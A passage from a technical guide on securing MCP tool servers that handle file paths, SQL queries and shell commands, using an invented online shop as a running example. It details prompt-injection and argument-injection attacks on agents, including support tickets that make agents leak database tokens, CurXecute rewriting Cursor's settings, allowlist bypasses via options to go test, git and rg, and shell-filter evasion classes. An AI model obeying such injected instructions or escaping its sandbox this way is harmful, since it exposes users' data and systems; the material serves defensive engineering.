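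`is_forbidden` refuses files that are likely to hold credentials. Snyk lists private keys for remote logins, AWS access keys, `.env` files with an application's secrets and login tokens for the package manager npm. The reference Filesystem server does not block such files, according to a November 2026 comparison published on Glama by a rival server's developer. The rival blocks them by default. Because `is_forbidden` is a denylist, it will miss a password in `notes.txt`, so it can't replace a root directory that contains no secrets.

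### A file path taken from a URL

The check works only if the tool's author knows that an argument will become a path, and the argument's name may not make this clear. In lanhu-mcp, an MCP server for managing project messages, the tool `lanhu_say` has a parameter called `url`, which a reviewer might check only for SSRF. But Sun and colleagues found that the server extracted a project number from the URL and inserted it into a file path. The developer expected digits but never checked for them, so an attacker could supply a path instead and read files outside the intended directory.

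At first, when the researchers' automated system supplied a path instead of a number, the agent "corrected" the URL by restoring a numeric value. After several attempts, the system found a URL that looked normal enough for the agent to pass on unchanged. Because the system had framed the request as a fault diagnosis, the agent also displayed the file's contents in its reply. The agent's corrections made the flaw harder to find, but the server was still vulnerable.

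Allowing only digits in the project number would have stopped the attack by excluding slashes and dots. Sun and colleagues stress that tools that need real paths must check each path after all transformations. Extracting a value from a URL and decoding it are both transformations, so a check on the original URL would have been too early.

### When writing a file runs a program

Reading a file can reveal a secret, but writing one is riskier because other programs may act on its contents, even if the tool that wrote it can't run commands.

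Beber demonstrated this on a Mac, where settings files called Launch Agents specify which programs start at login. He used the link flaw to make the Filesystem server write such a file, and the Calculator app opened when the user next logged in. An attacker could start a malicious program the same way, and could also target scheduled jobs or system libraries. The program runs with the privileges of whoever starts it, which may be greater than the attacker's.

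These files lay outside the permitted directory, so a correct path check would have protected them, but other dangerous files lie inside it. A Git repository can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before saving a change. Hooks are in a subfolder of the project, where a coding agent can normally write. The programming environment's own files can also be dangerous. According to Canyon Road, Cursor shipped with the relevant protection turned off, so it would run commands from a project's task file as soon as the user opened the folder.

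An agent's own settings are an especially attractive target. In an attack on Cursor called CurXecute, a response from an MCP server contained hostile instructions to create the file that lists Cursor's MCP servers and the commands that start them. If the file did not already exist and automatic execution was on, Cursor ran the attacker's command without asking. Canyon Road, whose product intercepts such operations, blames the lack of an independent control beneath the agent. Cymulate's *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind. Part 1* reports that agents from several vendors allowed a similar sandbox escape through their own configuration.

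A write tool should therefore resolve the path, then refuse to write to hooks, startup scripts and agent settings, taking letter case into account. Keeping those files where the tool's account has no write permission is safer still. Even with these restrictions, a coding agent needs a sandbox because the code it writes will run.

An easier solution for a support agent that produces reports is to have it write to an empty directory from which no program runs anything, with file names chosen by the server. The server should create each file with an option that makes creation fail if the name is already in use, even by a link. This also prevents the tool from overwriting existing files. The reference server's `write_file` overwrites them without confirmation, according to the comparison on Glama.

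### Identifiers instead of paths

A tool can accept an identifier instead of a path if the server already knows which files the model may need, such as uploads or the results of earlier calls. A path is more useful when the file's location matters. For example, if a programmer asks for a new test beside an existing one, the agent has to browse folders to find the right place.

An identifier is still a string from the model, so a server that inserts it into a path repeats lanhu-mcp's mistake. nanohub-mcp's *Security and input hardening*, a guide for authors of scientific tools, gives an example in which each identifier has a fixed prefix followed only by letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. One helper function turns every identifier into a location, and no other code may open a file directly from a tool's argument.

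The shop looks up its references in a database:

```python
def read_attachment(attachment_id):
    customer = login.current_customer()
    record = uploads.find(id=attachment_id, owner=customer)
    require(record is not None and record.expires > now())
    return read_file(record.stored_name)
```

The database lookup requires an exact match, so a garbled reference returns no file. The customer's file name appears in the chat as a label but never becomes part of a path, because the customer could have put `..` in it. `read_file` still checks `stored_name`, the name the server gave the file, in case a bug elsewhere in the shop's software lets a bad value into the database.

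Archives need separate treatment because a ZIP file can contain links and file names that point outside the directory where a program unpacks it. If the shop unpacked customers' archives, it could put a dangerous link into its own uploads directory. The shop therefore leaves archives packed, and the agent asks the customer to upload her photos individually.

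## Restricting what a database query can read or change

`read_attachment` looks up a reference by running a database query that a developer wrote, and the model supplies only the reference. With `query_orders(sql)`, the model writes the whole query. The shop replaced that tool, but agents that analyze data often need one like it. The two designs fail in different ways and need different protection.

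### A value in a query, or a query from the model

Suppose the shop's first replacement for `query_orders` was `get_orders(customer_id)`. The tool's code contains a query that selects one customer's orders by customer number, and the model supplies the number. A careless developer could build the query by joining the fixed text and the value into one string. Nothing in that string would show the database which part came from the model. A value with the right punctuation could end the comparison early, and the database would treat the rest of the value as SQL. An attacker could use this technique, called SQL injection, to remove the condition that limits the query to one customer, or to read another table.

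A parameterized query prevents SQL injection by keeping the command and the value apart:

```python
def get_orders(customer_id):
    return db.run(
        "SELECT number, placed_on, status FROM orders "
        "WHERE customer_id = %s",
        [customer_id])
```

The `%s` is a placeholder for the value. The database parses the command before it uses the value, so it can only compare the value with the numbers in the `customer_id` column. Some database drivers instead insert the value into the command themselves and escape its punctuation, which is safe only if they do it correctly.

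Parameters can't replace table or column names, because the database needs those names to work out the command's structure. *Submit #836490* (BlackBird_BB, 2026) reports an MCP server for MySQL that took a table name from an address and inserted it directly into a query. Hostile instructions could make the model supply such an address, and the query ran with all the permissions of the server's database account, typically an administrator account. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-11529* (2026), version 0.3.0 fixes the flaw. A tool that needs a variable table name should look it up in an allowlist.

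Query parameters prevent SQL injection by keeping data from being run as a command, but they don't help when the model writes the whole query. The argument of `query_orders(sql)` is already a command, and it can be a valid query that reads every customer's address. Only the database's permissions can make such a tool safe, because the database applies them to every query.

### SQL injection in the SQLite server

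Anthropic published a reference MCP server for SQLite, a small database that stores its data in a single file. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* explains that the server inserted untrusted input into SQL commands without checking it.

Trend Micro describes a support system much like the shop's. A customer submits a ticket through a web form, and an agent stores it through the SQLite server. The ticket's text contains SQL that completes the expected entry and then creates a second one, which has the status "open" and contains instructions for a model. If the company screens only "pending" tickets for prompt injection, this second entry is not screened. When a support bot later processes the open tickets, it follows the instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

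Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on 11 June 2025. Anthropic had archived the code two weeks earlier and replied that a flaw in an archived demonstration was out of scope. Developers had already copied the code more than 5,000 times. The code carried a clear warning against production use, but Trend Micro suspects that many copies are in production.

Trend Micro recommends parameterized queries, but its sample patch solves only part of the problem. In the patched tool, the model supplies a query and a separate list of values, and the tool rejects any query that contains a semicolon. If the model puts the ticket's text in the list of values, the database can no longer run that text as SQL. But the model still writes the query, so hostile instructions can make it read any table in the database file.

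### The read-only bypass in the Postgres server

Anthropic's reference server for the PostgreSQL database was designed to run queries written by a model. To make them harmless, it ran each query in a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database handles as a unit, and PostgreSQL blocks changes inside a read-only transaction.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows how a query could escape the transaction meant to restrict it. The server's database driver accepted several statements in one string. If the first statement ended the transaction, PostgreSQL ran the rest outside it, with all the account's permissions. In the researchers' example, a chatbot user describes the query as preparation for a migration, and the query deletes all the tables in the database.

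The fixed server runs the query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single command, and closes the database connection after each call. The old server kept connections open for reuse, so one caller could affect the next even if the account had few permissions. For example, an attacker could cut a connection's time limit to one millisecond, which would make other users' queries on that connection fail.

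The fix reached few users. A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the server's release in November 2024. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a patch in April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, released the patch the day it arrived. Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the project on 29 May, but did not update the downloadable package, which still had about 21,000 downloads a week in August.

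### Why text filters fail

Many database tools try to recognize dangerous queries by their text. The simplest filter checks the first keyword, since a query that reads data normally starts with `SELECT`. Researchers at the internet company Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found that the one for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, checked only this keyword. Callers could read any table, and in the server's network mode they did not need to log in. The first keyword also does not reliably show whether a query changes data. In PostgreSQL, for example, a query that starts with `WITH` can delete rows in its first part and return them in its second.

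A filter that rejects a fixed list of dangerous phrases and requires an approved first keyword fails if the database accepts several statements in one string. Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, describes such a filter in `run_sql_readonly`, a tool in ProxySQL, which is a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases. After checking a query, the tool sent the original string over a connection that allowed multiple statements. Sawicki submitted a harmless query followed by a command to rename a table. The tool reported only the harmless query's result, but he checked the database directly and found that the second command had renamed the table.

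Checking only part of the input has the same effect. Akamai found that the MCP server for Apache Doris, another analytics database, checked only the first part of each query. The server also put the database name, a separate argument, in front of the query without checking it, so an attacker could insert commands through the name.

Functions are harder to filter because they can appear inside a query that otherwise only reads. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports an incomplete denylist in the company's PostgreSQL server for MCP. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the filter blocked the keyword `SET`, which changes a session's settings, but missed the function `set_config`, which does the same thing. It also missed functions that open a network connection from the database, so a query could cause SSRF without any call to `fetch_page`.

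A second flaw in that server let a query run operating system commands in the default read-only mode. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), this worked only on databases that customers managed themselves, and only if the server's account was a superuser or had explicit permission to run programs.

Comments and quotation marks can hide a forbidden word from a filter. SQL allows a comment almost anywhere that it allows a space, so a pattern that expects two words side by side may miss them if a comment separates them. MySQL also executes the contents of one kind of comment. Inline comments could defeat the read-only check in AWS's MySQL server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and says that the real boundary is the MySQL user's permissions. The agent framework langroid used a pattern meant to block functions that read files. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54760*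 explains that an attacker could get past it by putting the function's name in quotation marks, adding a comment after it or writing its full name with a prefix.

A parser avoids many of these mistakes because it breaks a query into its grammatical parts, as the database does. An early 2026 code review of several servers, *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check*, judged that only Postgres MCP Pro had the correct architecture, because it used a parser. That server later turned out to have a critical flaw. It checked function names in only one type of grammatical part, according to IONIX's *CVE-2026-85620*. PostgreSQL also allows a function in the `FROM` clause, where a table's name usually goes, and the parser classifies it differently there, so the check missed it. An attacker could therefore read files on the database's machine.

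A parser is still worth having because it stops crude attacks and can give the model a useful error message. But according to the page for the query tool dbread on PyPI, the Python package index, a single gap in the tool's parser can let a write through if the database account has write permission.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for application developers and offers an MCP server for them. In mid-2025, a team at General Analysis showed how a support ticket could make an agent leak data through that server. The attack required neither SQL injection nor a flaw in a filter.

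*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarizes a demonstration in which a developer asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent connects to the database with the `service_role` role, which is exempt from row-level security, PostgreSQL's system for limiting which rows an account can see. One ticket contains instructions to read a private table, `integration_tokens`, and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent does so with two ordinary queries, and the attacker, who can read replies to the ticket, then sees the tokens.

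Every query was valid, and the database role had permission to run it. The one server supplied all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, and the agent could send data out by writing it to a table that the attacker could read. Supabase already recommended a read-only mode, which would have blocked those writes, but Willison wanted the documentation to warn about prompt injection much more explicitly.

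Supabase responded in September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which stressed that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that the protocol does not bypass row-level security. The second point is correct, but row-level security gave no protection in this case because PostgreSQL doesn't apply it to an exempt role. Supabase acknowledged that the server had run with higher privileges.

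Supabase reported that it had wrapped query results in warnings against following commands in the data, and had tested these warnings on weaker models, which are more likely to follow such commands. It had also experimented with models that detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now tells developers never to connect an agent directly to production data and to use test or anonymized data instead. It also recommends approving each tool call by hand, though it expects users to tire of this.

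That advice suits a programmer building an application. A support agent has to read real orders, so the shop needs restrictions that work on live data.

### Restrictions in the database

The first restriction is a separate database role, an account that only the agent's tool uses. AWS calls this the strongest control. For an agent that only reads, AWS recommends granting permission to connect and to read the schemas (groups of tables) that the agent needs. It warns against using a superuser or the main administrator's account, because these accounts can read stored credentials, end other users' sessions and ignore row-level security. Even a well-chosen role exposes every row of every table it can read.

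A view, which is a stored query that other queries can use like a table, can hide columns. The shop could create one that shows an order's number, date and status but not the delivery address, and let the agent's role read the view but not the `orders` table. The view would still include every customer's orders. Views can also weaken row-level security, because PostgreSQL normally reads the underlying table with the permissions of the view's owner. If the owner is exempt from row-level security, it doesn't restrict anyone who reads the table through the view. The `security_invoker` option makes PostgreSQL apply the caller's permissions instead, but then the role needs direct access to the columns that the view shows.

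Row-level security limits the rows. An administrator writes a policy, a condition that PostgreSQL adds to every query on a table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer')::int);
```

Before each query, the tool stores the logged-in customer's number in the setting `shop.customer`. *MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) recommends doing this with `SET LOCAL`, which keeps the value for only one transaction. An ordinary `SET` keeps it for the whole session, so software that shares connections among users may give another customer a session that still holds the first customer's number.

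This works well for a query that a developer wrote, but a query that the model writes can bypass the policy by calling `set_config` to change the customer number in `shop.customer` before PostgreSQL reads the table. PostgreSQL then returns someone else's orders without an error. HOL warns that an attacker could also use `set_config` to turn off the `row_security` setting, but this is less serious because PostgreSQL then returns an error for any query that a policy would have filtered.

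One solution is to give each customer a separate database role and base the policy on the role that logged in, which a query can't change. The shop then has to manage one role per customer. Alternatively, the tool can copy the customer's own rows into a temporary database, with file and network access disabled, and run the model's query there. The tool can then allow any query, because the temporary database contains no other customer's data.

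A database role with no permission to write can't change data directly. AWS also recommends making the role's transactions read-only by default, but a session can override that default, so the role's write permissions still have to be withheld. The role may still be able to change data by calling a stored procedure that runs with the permissions of the procedure's owner. The administrator has to revoke access to such procedures, and to functions that open files or network connections.

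Most importantly, read-only access doesn't keep data private. Magebit, whose tool runs `SELECT` queries on databases of the online shop software Magento, warns that the tool gives the client bulk read access to the production database. The Supabase attacker needed a database write to get the tokens out, but a customer attacking the shop's support agent could get data more simply, through the agent's replies.

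Allowing only one statement per call closes the gap that Datadog and Sawicki exploited. The tool should enforce this through the database driver, with a prepared statement or a connection that does not support multiple statements. Counting semicolons is less reliable because they also occur in quoted text, such as a delivery note. A single statement can still read a whole table or call a dangerous function.

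Limits on time and rows reduce the harm a bad query can do. Socket lists the defaults of one server for the MariaDB database as 30 seconds and 1,000 rows. Datadog's attack showed that a time limit stored in the database's session settings is only a default, so the tool should also run its own timer and cancel queries that take too long. SQL can combine thousands of names into a single row, so the tool also needs a limit on the size of the result. An attacker can still stay within all these limits by requesting a little data at a time.

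The last restriction, logging, helps the shop discover an attack and work out whose data it exposed, but prevents nothing by itself. Vivek recommends recording the customer, the exact query, the number of rows returned and the time taken, and sending an alert when the tool rejects a query. Queries often contain names and addresses, so the log needs its own access rules. The log becomes another source of prompt injection if an agent reads it.

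### GraphQL, graph queries and search syntax

The same problems occur in other query languages. In GraphQL, a language for requesting data from web services, a query names the fields to return and can follow links from one record to the next. Apollo GraphQL (2026) says that its MCP server checks each query against the service's schema and by default removes every operation that changes data. Developers can permit specific changes they have written in advance, or let the model make any change the schema allows.

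The schema check confirms that a query is well formed, but not that this customer may see the answer. If the shop's service linked orders to products and products back to orders, a query could start from a customer's own order for a kettle and list everyone else who bought one. The code that returns each record has to check who is asking. The service should also limit how many links a query can follow, because each one can multiply the work.

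Neo4j is a graph database, which stores records together with the links between them. Its MCP server has a read-only mode, which the server enforced by checking queries against a text pattern, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-35402*. Queries in Cypher, Neo4j's query language, can call procedures from an add-on library, APOC, and some of these got past the pattern. An attacker could use them to change data or make the database send network requests. Wiz rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10. Version 0.6.0 of the server has stricter checks, but according to the maintainers' advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-X3CV-R3G3-FPG9* (2026), only limiting the permissions of the database credentials can guarantee limits on what the server does.

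A search box may accept a query language with field names, wildcards and operators such as `OR`. Suppose a tool searches old support messages by joining a filter for the current customer and the model's search words into one string. An `OR` among those words could bypass the filter and return other customers' messages. The tool should send the filter in a separate part of the request and have the search engine treat the words as plain text.

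### What each tool can reach in the shop's database

Suppose the shop's database has six tables. All the numbers are invented.

| Table | Rows |
|---|---|
| `customers` | 40,000 |
| `orders` | 120,000 |
| `order_items` | 300,000 |
| `support_messages` | 60,000 |
| `staff` | 25 |
| `supplier_passwords` | 15 |

A customer with three orders writes to the support agent, and her message contains hostile instructions that the model follows. What she can reach depends on the tool and the database role:

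| Tool and role | Tables within reach | Rows within reach | Can change data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `query_orders(sql)`, administrator's role | 6 | 520,040 | Yes |
| `query_orders(sql)`, role that can read every table | 6 | 520,040 | No |
| `query_orders(sql)`, role that can read one view of `orders` | 1, through the view | 120,000 | No |
| `get_orders(customer_id)`, number from the model | 1 | 3 per call on average, 120,000 over many calls | No |
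| `get_orders()`, number from the login system | 1 | 3 | No |

Making the role read-only leaves all 520,040 rows exposed, including the supplier passwords. The view removes five tables but still shows every order.

A tool such as `get_orders(customer_id)` is safe from SQL injection, and each call returns only one customer's orders, but an attacker can have the model try other customer IDs. If the shop has 40,000 customers, she could get every order in 40,000 calls. A limit on calls would slow her down, but if she wants only her neighbor's orders, she needs just one call with the right ID.

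`list_recent_orders()` takes the customer number from the login system instead. Its database role can read only the columns the tool returns, and row-level security repeats the customer check in case a developer later omits it from a new query. The row-level security policy is reliable here because the model can't add a call to `set_config`.

The shop's staff still want to ask questions that no template answers, such as which products customers return most often. They use a separate agent, unavailable to customers, with a SQL tool that runs on a nightly copy of `orders` and `order_items`. The model may write any query and can read 420,000 rows, but the copy contains no passwords, customer numbers, addresses or delivery notes.

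## Restricting which shell commands can run

The shop's staff can let a model write any SQL query because the copied database contains little worth stealing. A shell is harder to restrict because it can start any program its account is allowed to run, and many of those programs can read files, send data or start other programs. The shop therefore removed `run_diagnostic(command)` from the support agent. Its engineers still want their own agent for investigating faults, and other tools may use a shell internally even if they don't take commands as input.

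### What a shell does before a program starts

A shell such as bash turns a line of text into instructions for starting programs. An engineer might type this harmless command to see the latest entries in the payment logs:

```bash
cat "$LOG_DIR"/pay*.log | tail -n 20
```

Before either program starts, the shell works through several steps:

1. It divides the line into commands and words. The vertical bar ends the first command and passes its output to the second. A semicolon would also end the command, and the shell would then run whatever came next.
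2. It replaces `$LOG_DIR` with the value of that variable, here `/var/log/shop`. If the line contained a command substitution, which is a command written inside another, the shell would run the inner command now and insert its output.
3. It splits unquoted results at spaces, then replaces `pay*.log` with the names of all matching files.
4. It removes the quotation marks.
5. It starts each program with a list of arguments. `cat` receives the full names of the log files, and `tail` receives `-n` and `20`.

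In command injection, an attacker's value becomes part of the command text before the shell starts processing it, so its punctuation can change any step of that processing. Quotation marks around the value don't reliably prevent this. The value can contain a quotation mark that closes them early, and bash still replaces variables and runs command substitutions inside double quotes.

A tool can avoid all five steps by starting the program directly:

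```python
subprocess.run(["tail", "-n", "20", log_file], shell=False)
```

The operating system can run a program directly with a list of arguments, so a shell doesn't have to parse them. If `log_file` contains a semicolon, `tail` looks for a file with a semicolon in its name and reports that the file doesn't exist.

Passing arguments as a list does not help if the program being started is a shell or passes its arguments to one. Windows uses a shell to run batch files. The remote login program `ssh` joins its arguments into one string and sends it to a shell on the other machine. If `run_diagnostic` used `ssh` to reach the payment server, a shell on the server would still interpret the shop's argument list as shell text.

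### Shells hidden behind other inputs

The program mcp-remote connects AI applications that can only start local MCP servers to remote ones. The user puts the remote server's URL in a settings file, and mcp-remote relays the messages. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how a malicious server could use this program to run commands on the user's computer. (RCE stands for remote code execution.)

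If a server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens the address in a browser. On Windows, mcp-remote used the `open` package, which ran a PowerShell command containing the address. PowerShell evaluates certain expressions inside text, so an attacker could put a command in the address and PowerShell would run it. The package encoded the whole PowerShell command, but this gave no protection because PowerShell decoded it before running it.

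The URL parser limited the attack at first. It converted spaces into `%20`, so the researchers could start a program but not give it arguments. Then they found that the parser didn't convert spaces in a URL with an invented scheme, which let them run any command.

On macOS and Linux, `open` passes the address to another program without using a shell. An attacker could still use a `file` URL to start programs, but would have little control over their arguments.

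The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affects mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. JFrog rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10. The attack doesn't depend on a model, because it happens while mcp-remote is connecting. If the user has configured an unencrypted `http` address, an attacker on the local network could also impersonate an honest server.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires clients to accept only `https` login addresses, or `http` for a server on the same machine during development, and not to open them with a shell. Both rules are necessary. The scheme check stops `file` URLs, which work without a shell. But JFrog also started a program from an ordinary `http` address with an expression in the host name, and only avoiding PowerShell stops that kind of attack.

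The second case is Framelink's MCP server, which gives coding agents the layout and images of designs made in the program Figma. It had 600,000 downloads, according to Imperva's *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server*. The server normally requested data from Figma with an HTTP function and used a shell only if that request failed, for example because of a company's proxy. It then inserted the URL and headers into a `curl` command and gave the command to the shell as a string, so punctuation in the URL or headers could start another command.

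NVD's *CVE-2025-53967 Detail*, an entry in the US vulnerability database, confirms that a remote attacker needed no login. The server accepted connections from the whole network by default, though developers might have assumed that only their own computer could reach it. Someone on the same public Wi-Fi could call its tools directly, and a malicious website could reach them through DNS rebinding. Running the server in local mode prevented both kinds of access, but prompt injection could still make a model send the dangerous value.

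Imperva first contacted the maintainers on 8 July 2025. A public pull request revealed details of the flaw on 22 July. The maintainers' first fix, in August, was incomplete. Version 0.6.3 completed the repair on 29 September, almost ten weeks after the details became public.

The simplest way to fix such a fallback is to drop `curl` and give the HTTP library the company's proxy settings. If the server must keep `curl`, it should start it with a list of arguments. The server can also require Figma's file and image identifiers to match their usual format, which excludes quotation marks and spaces. Developers need to test the fallback by making the first request fail, because the fallback code never runs when the connection works.

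Bytebot used a shell to write to a file path supplied to its tool. The repair described earlier, writing the file without a shell, is stronger than adding quotation marks around the path. Sun and colleagues found that context-sync, a server that offers a Git tool, put double quotes around a path before passing it to a shell. A path that contained a double quote could close the quotation and add a command. The repair is to start Git with a list of arguments.

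As with lanhu-mcp, the agent at first corrected the malicious value, here by escaping the quotation marks or substituting an ordinary file name. The researchers' system kept rewriting its prompt and eventually presented the path as text that the agent must not modify. By the seventh round, the agent passed the path on unchanged. A developer who tried the attack through an agent only once might have concluded that the tool was safe.

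A reviewer can find hidden shells by searching the code for functions that start one, such as `exec` in Node.js, and tracing what goes into the command string they receive. The search should include dependencies. In mcp-remote, the server's own code only called `open`, and the package that provides `open` started PowerShell.

### Approved programs with dangerous options

Coding agents need to run commands, and asking the user to approve each one is slow. Many agents therefore have an allowlist of programs, such as `find`, `grep` and `git`, that may run without confirmation. In October 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported that it had bypassed such restrictions in three popular agents. Its report, *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, does not name the products because the company was still coordinating disclosure with their developers.

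Most agents that allow only approved programs start them without a shell, so an attacker can't use a semicolon to add a second command. But these agents often check only the program's name. This allows argument injection, in which the attacker supplies an option that makes an approved program do something unintended.

The first agent let the model run `go test`, which tests Go programs. One of its options sets which program runs the tests. The researchers used this option to start a shell, which downloaded and ran code from their server. Neither the shell nor the download program was on the allowlist, but the agent checked only `go test`.

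The second agent had a shorter list and filtered some well-known dangerous options, but it missed two. One lets `git show` write its output to a file, and the other lets `rg`, a search program, run a chosen program on each file before searching it. The researchers used the first option to create a script and the second to run it. The agent was supposed to ask before creating any file, and it had refused an earlier attempt.

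The third agent had a separate tool for each task instead of letting the model write commands. Its file search tool put the model's search text into a list of arguments for the program `fd`. This design prevents command injection. But `fd` treats an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option, and the code put the search text where an option could also appear. The researchers first had the agent create a Python file. They then asked for what looked like an ordinary search for an odd piece of text, which `fd` would read as an option to run Python on each file it found.

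Each attack needed only one prompt. According to Trail of Bits, the same prompts also work when an agent finds them in a code comment, a repository or a log.

Another security company, OX Security, found the same weakness in Flowise, a platform for building AI applications. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that Flowise allowed only certain commands and removed special characters from their arguments. One allowed command was `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages and has an option that accepts a complete command. OX Security used this option to run a program that Flowise would otherwise have blocked.

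Blocking dangerous options one by one rarely works. Trail of Bits notes that common utilities have hundreds of options between them, and that projects such as GTFOBins catalog hundreds of legitimate programs that attackers can misuse. Many programs also accept shortened spellings of an option, which a filter must also recognize. A new version may add options that nobody has reviewed. An allowlist of options is safer if someone has checked what each permitted option does with its values.

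### The argument separator and its limits

If a tool must pass free text to a program, an argument separator can stop the program from reading the text as an option. Many command-line programs treat everything after a lone `--` as ordinary values. Trail of Bits recommends putting the separator directly before the model's text and all fixed options before the separator. With the separator in place, `fd` in the third agent would have searched for the odd text instead of reading it as an option.

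The tool's developer has to check that the program honors the `--` separator. `find` does not honor it reliably, because it uses a leading hyphen to recognize search conditions, some of which run programs or delete files. In many Git commands, `--` separates version names from file names, so a version name comes before the separator and Git can still read that name as an option. If a program has no reliable separator, the tool can refuse values that start with a hyphen, or use a library function instead of running the program.

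The separator also doesn't make the value itself safe. Paths and URLs still need the checks from the earlier sections.

### Filters that read the command before the shell does

Some agents give the model a real shell and filter each command before running it. The filter reads the command as written, but the shell expands and splits that text before passing it to programs. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026, examines how eleven open-source agents handle this difference. Adversa sells security services for AI systems, so it has an interest in alarming results, but it published its test cases and listed techniques that failed.

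Adversa started with an agent called Hermes and added ten popular coding and computer-use agents. It ran the agents' own filters on commands from five classes:

- Quotation marks inside a program's name hide the name from a filter, but the shell removes them.
- A variable can stand for a space, so the filter sees one word and the shell produces several.
- A command substitution can produce the program's name, which then doesn't appear in the original text.
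- Encoded text can hide a command that one program decodes and another passes to a shell.
- A permitted program can have an option with the same destructive effect as a forbidden program.

The first three classes exploit how the shell processes commands. The fourth splits a harmful action among programs that each look harmless on their own. The last, which is the problem Trail of Bits found, does not require disguising the harmful action.

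Adversa concluded that ten of the eleven agents were exploitable. Five of the ten had filters that let attacks through, and the other five relied on user confirmation or containers. Hermes, opencode and Goose compared the raw text of a command with forbidden patterns. All 16 test cases got past opencode's filter, and 22 of 23 got past Goose's. Roo Code and Cline, in its stricter optional mode, first divided the command into words. Cline missed only 2 of 13 cases, and Roo Code only 4 of 18. Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter had no filter by default. They asked the user to confirm commands, but the user could turn this off. OpenHands and SWE-agent ran commands in containers, and the attacks reached the host only in a mode that runs without one.

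In tests with live agents, the attack also required the model to write the harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Adversa used, refused direct requests to run one but complied when the same command appeared as a routine step in a project file or a tool's documentation. Adversa acknowledges that an attack succeeds without human confirmation only if someone has turned on automatic execution or turned off the container. It considers both settings common, especially on servers that build and test software unattended.

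The eleventh agent, Continue, did much better because its filter partly imitates the shell. It divides the command into words and removes quotation marks before comparing anything. If it finds a variable, it asks the user for approval, because it can't determine the result. It applies the same rules to any command inside a substitution, and the outer command can't get a more permissive decision than the inner one. It also asks for approval when a command passes text to a shell or another interpreter. It blocks a list of destructive commands whatever the user's settings.

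None of the 21 disguised commands got permission to run without a prompt, and in live tests with default settings, Continue either blocked each of the 24 commands or asked the user before running it. But Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips these prompts, and in that mode 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run. Only the six on the list of destructive commands remained blocked. Adversa also notes two gaps in the design, which are that a substitution inside a quoted argument can escape inspection and that the list cannot include every program with a destructive option.

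The filter also prompts the user about many harmless commands. For example, a reference to the user's home directory contains a variable, and creating a folder named after today's date often involves a substitution. Frequent prompts encourage people to turn on automatic mode, which removes most of the protection.

Even a filter that interpreted commands exactly as the shell does would miss some attacks. In one of Adversa's tests, a proposed code change included a Makefile, a file of build instructions, with a step that deleted the user's cloud credentials. Plandex read the file and ran `make test`, which triggered that step. The command contained nothing to expand or decode, and the harmful step was in the Makefile, which the attacker had written.

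Adversa calls a filter like Continue's "the only sound defense" for an agent that works directly on a developer's computer. It argues that a container can't protect the valuable files inside it, and that people often turn containers off. Trail of Bits prefers sandboxes and expects filtering without one to fail. The Makefile test supports Trail of Bits' view, and the gaps Adversa itself lists make "sound" too strong a word. Adversa's point about valuable files is a good reason to keep credentials out of the sandbox, which is easier than recognizing every command that might misuse them.

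### Five restrictions in order

The fewer parts of a command a model can choose, the fewer ways an attacker has to misuse it. This gives the following order, starting with the strongest restriction:

| Restriction | What the model controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operation | Whether to run it | The operation may itself be harmful if the model runs it at the wrong time |
| One program with fixed options | A value from a list, or a number within a range | The value may select a record the user should not see |
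| One program with an argument separator | Free text after the separator | The program may ignore the separator, or the text may name a forbidden file or address |
| Parsing before approval | The whole command | The parser may miss an option, a script may do the harm, or the user may approve too quickly |
| Free shell inside a sandbox | Any command | The command can do anything the sandbox permits |

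The first three rows require starting the program from a list of arguments, without a shell. Trail of Bits ranks the controls differently, with the sandbox first, separate tools for each program second and allowlists of program names last. Its ranking is for agents that need to run many commands. A sandbox is the most effective control for those agents because it limits every command, including any that a filter wrongly allows. A coding agent can also use parsing to catch obvious mistakes. Separate tools can run in a sandbox too, in case a program they start has a flaw.

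The table does not include an allowlist of program names because such a list still lets the model choose the command-line options, and the Trail of Bits and Flowise cases show that one option can be enough to run any program.

### `run_diagnostic` as three narrow tools

The engineers' new agent does not get `run_diagnostic` back. In the shop's invented log of 1,000 calls, 910 checked the payment page and 62 read error logs. Suppose that 41 of those 62 calls read the latest entries and 21 searched for an order number or an error message. Three tools, one for each of the first three restrictions, can do all of this:

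```python
LOGS = {"payment": "/var/log/shop/payment.log",
        "search": "/var/log/shop/search.log",
        "login": "/var/log/shop/login.log"}

def check_payment_page():
    return http_status("https://shop.example/pay")

def read_error_log(service):
    require(service in LOGS)
    return run(["/usr/bin/tail", "-n", "50", LOGS[service]])

def search_error_log(service, text):
    require(service in LOGS and 3 <= len(text) <= 100)
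    return run(["/usr/bin/grep", "-F", "-m", "50",
                "--", text, LOGS[service]])
```

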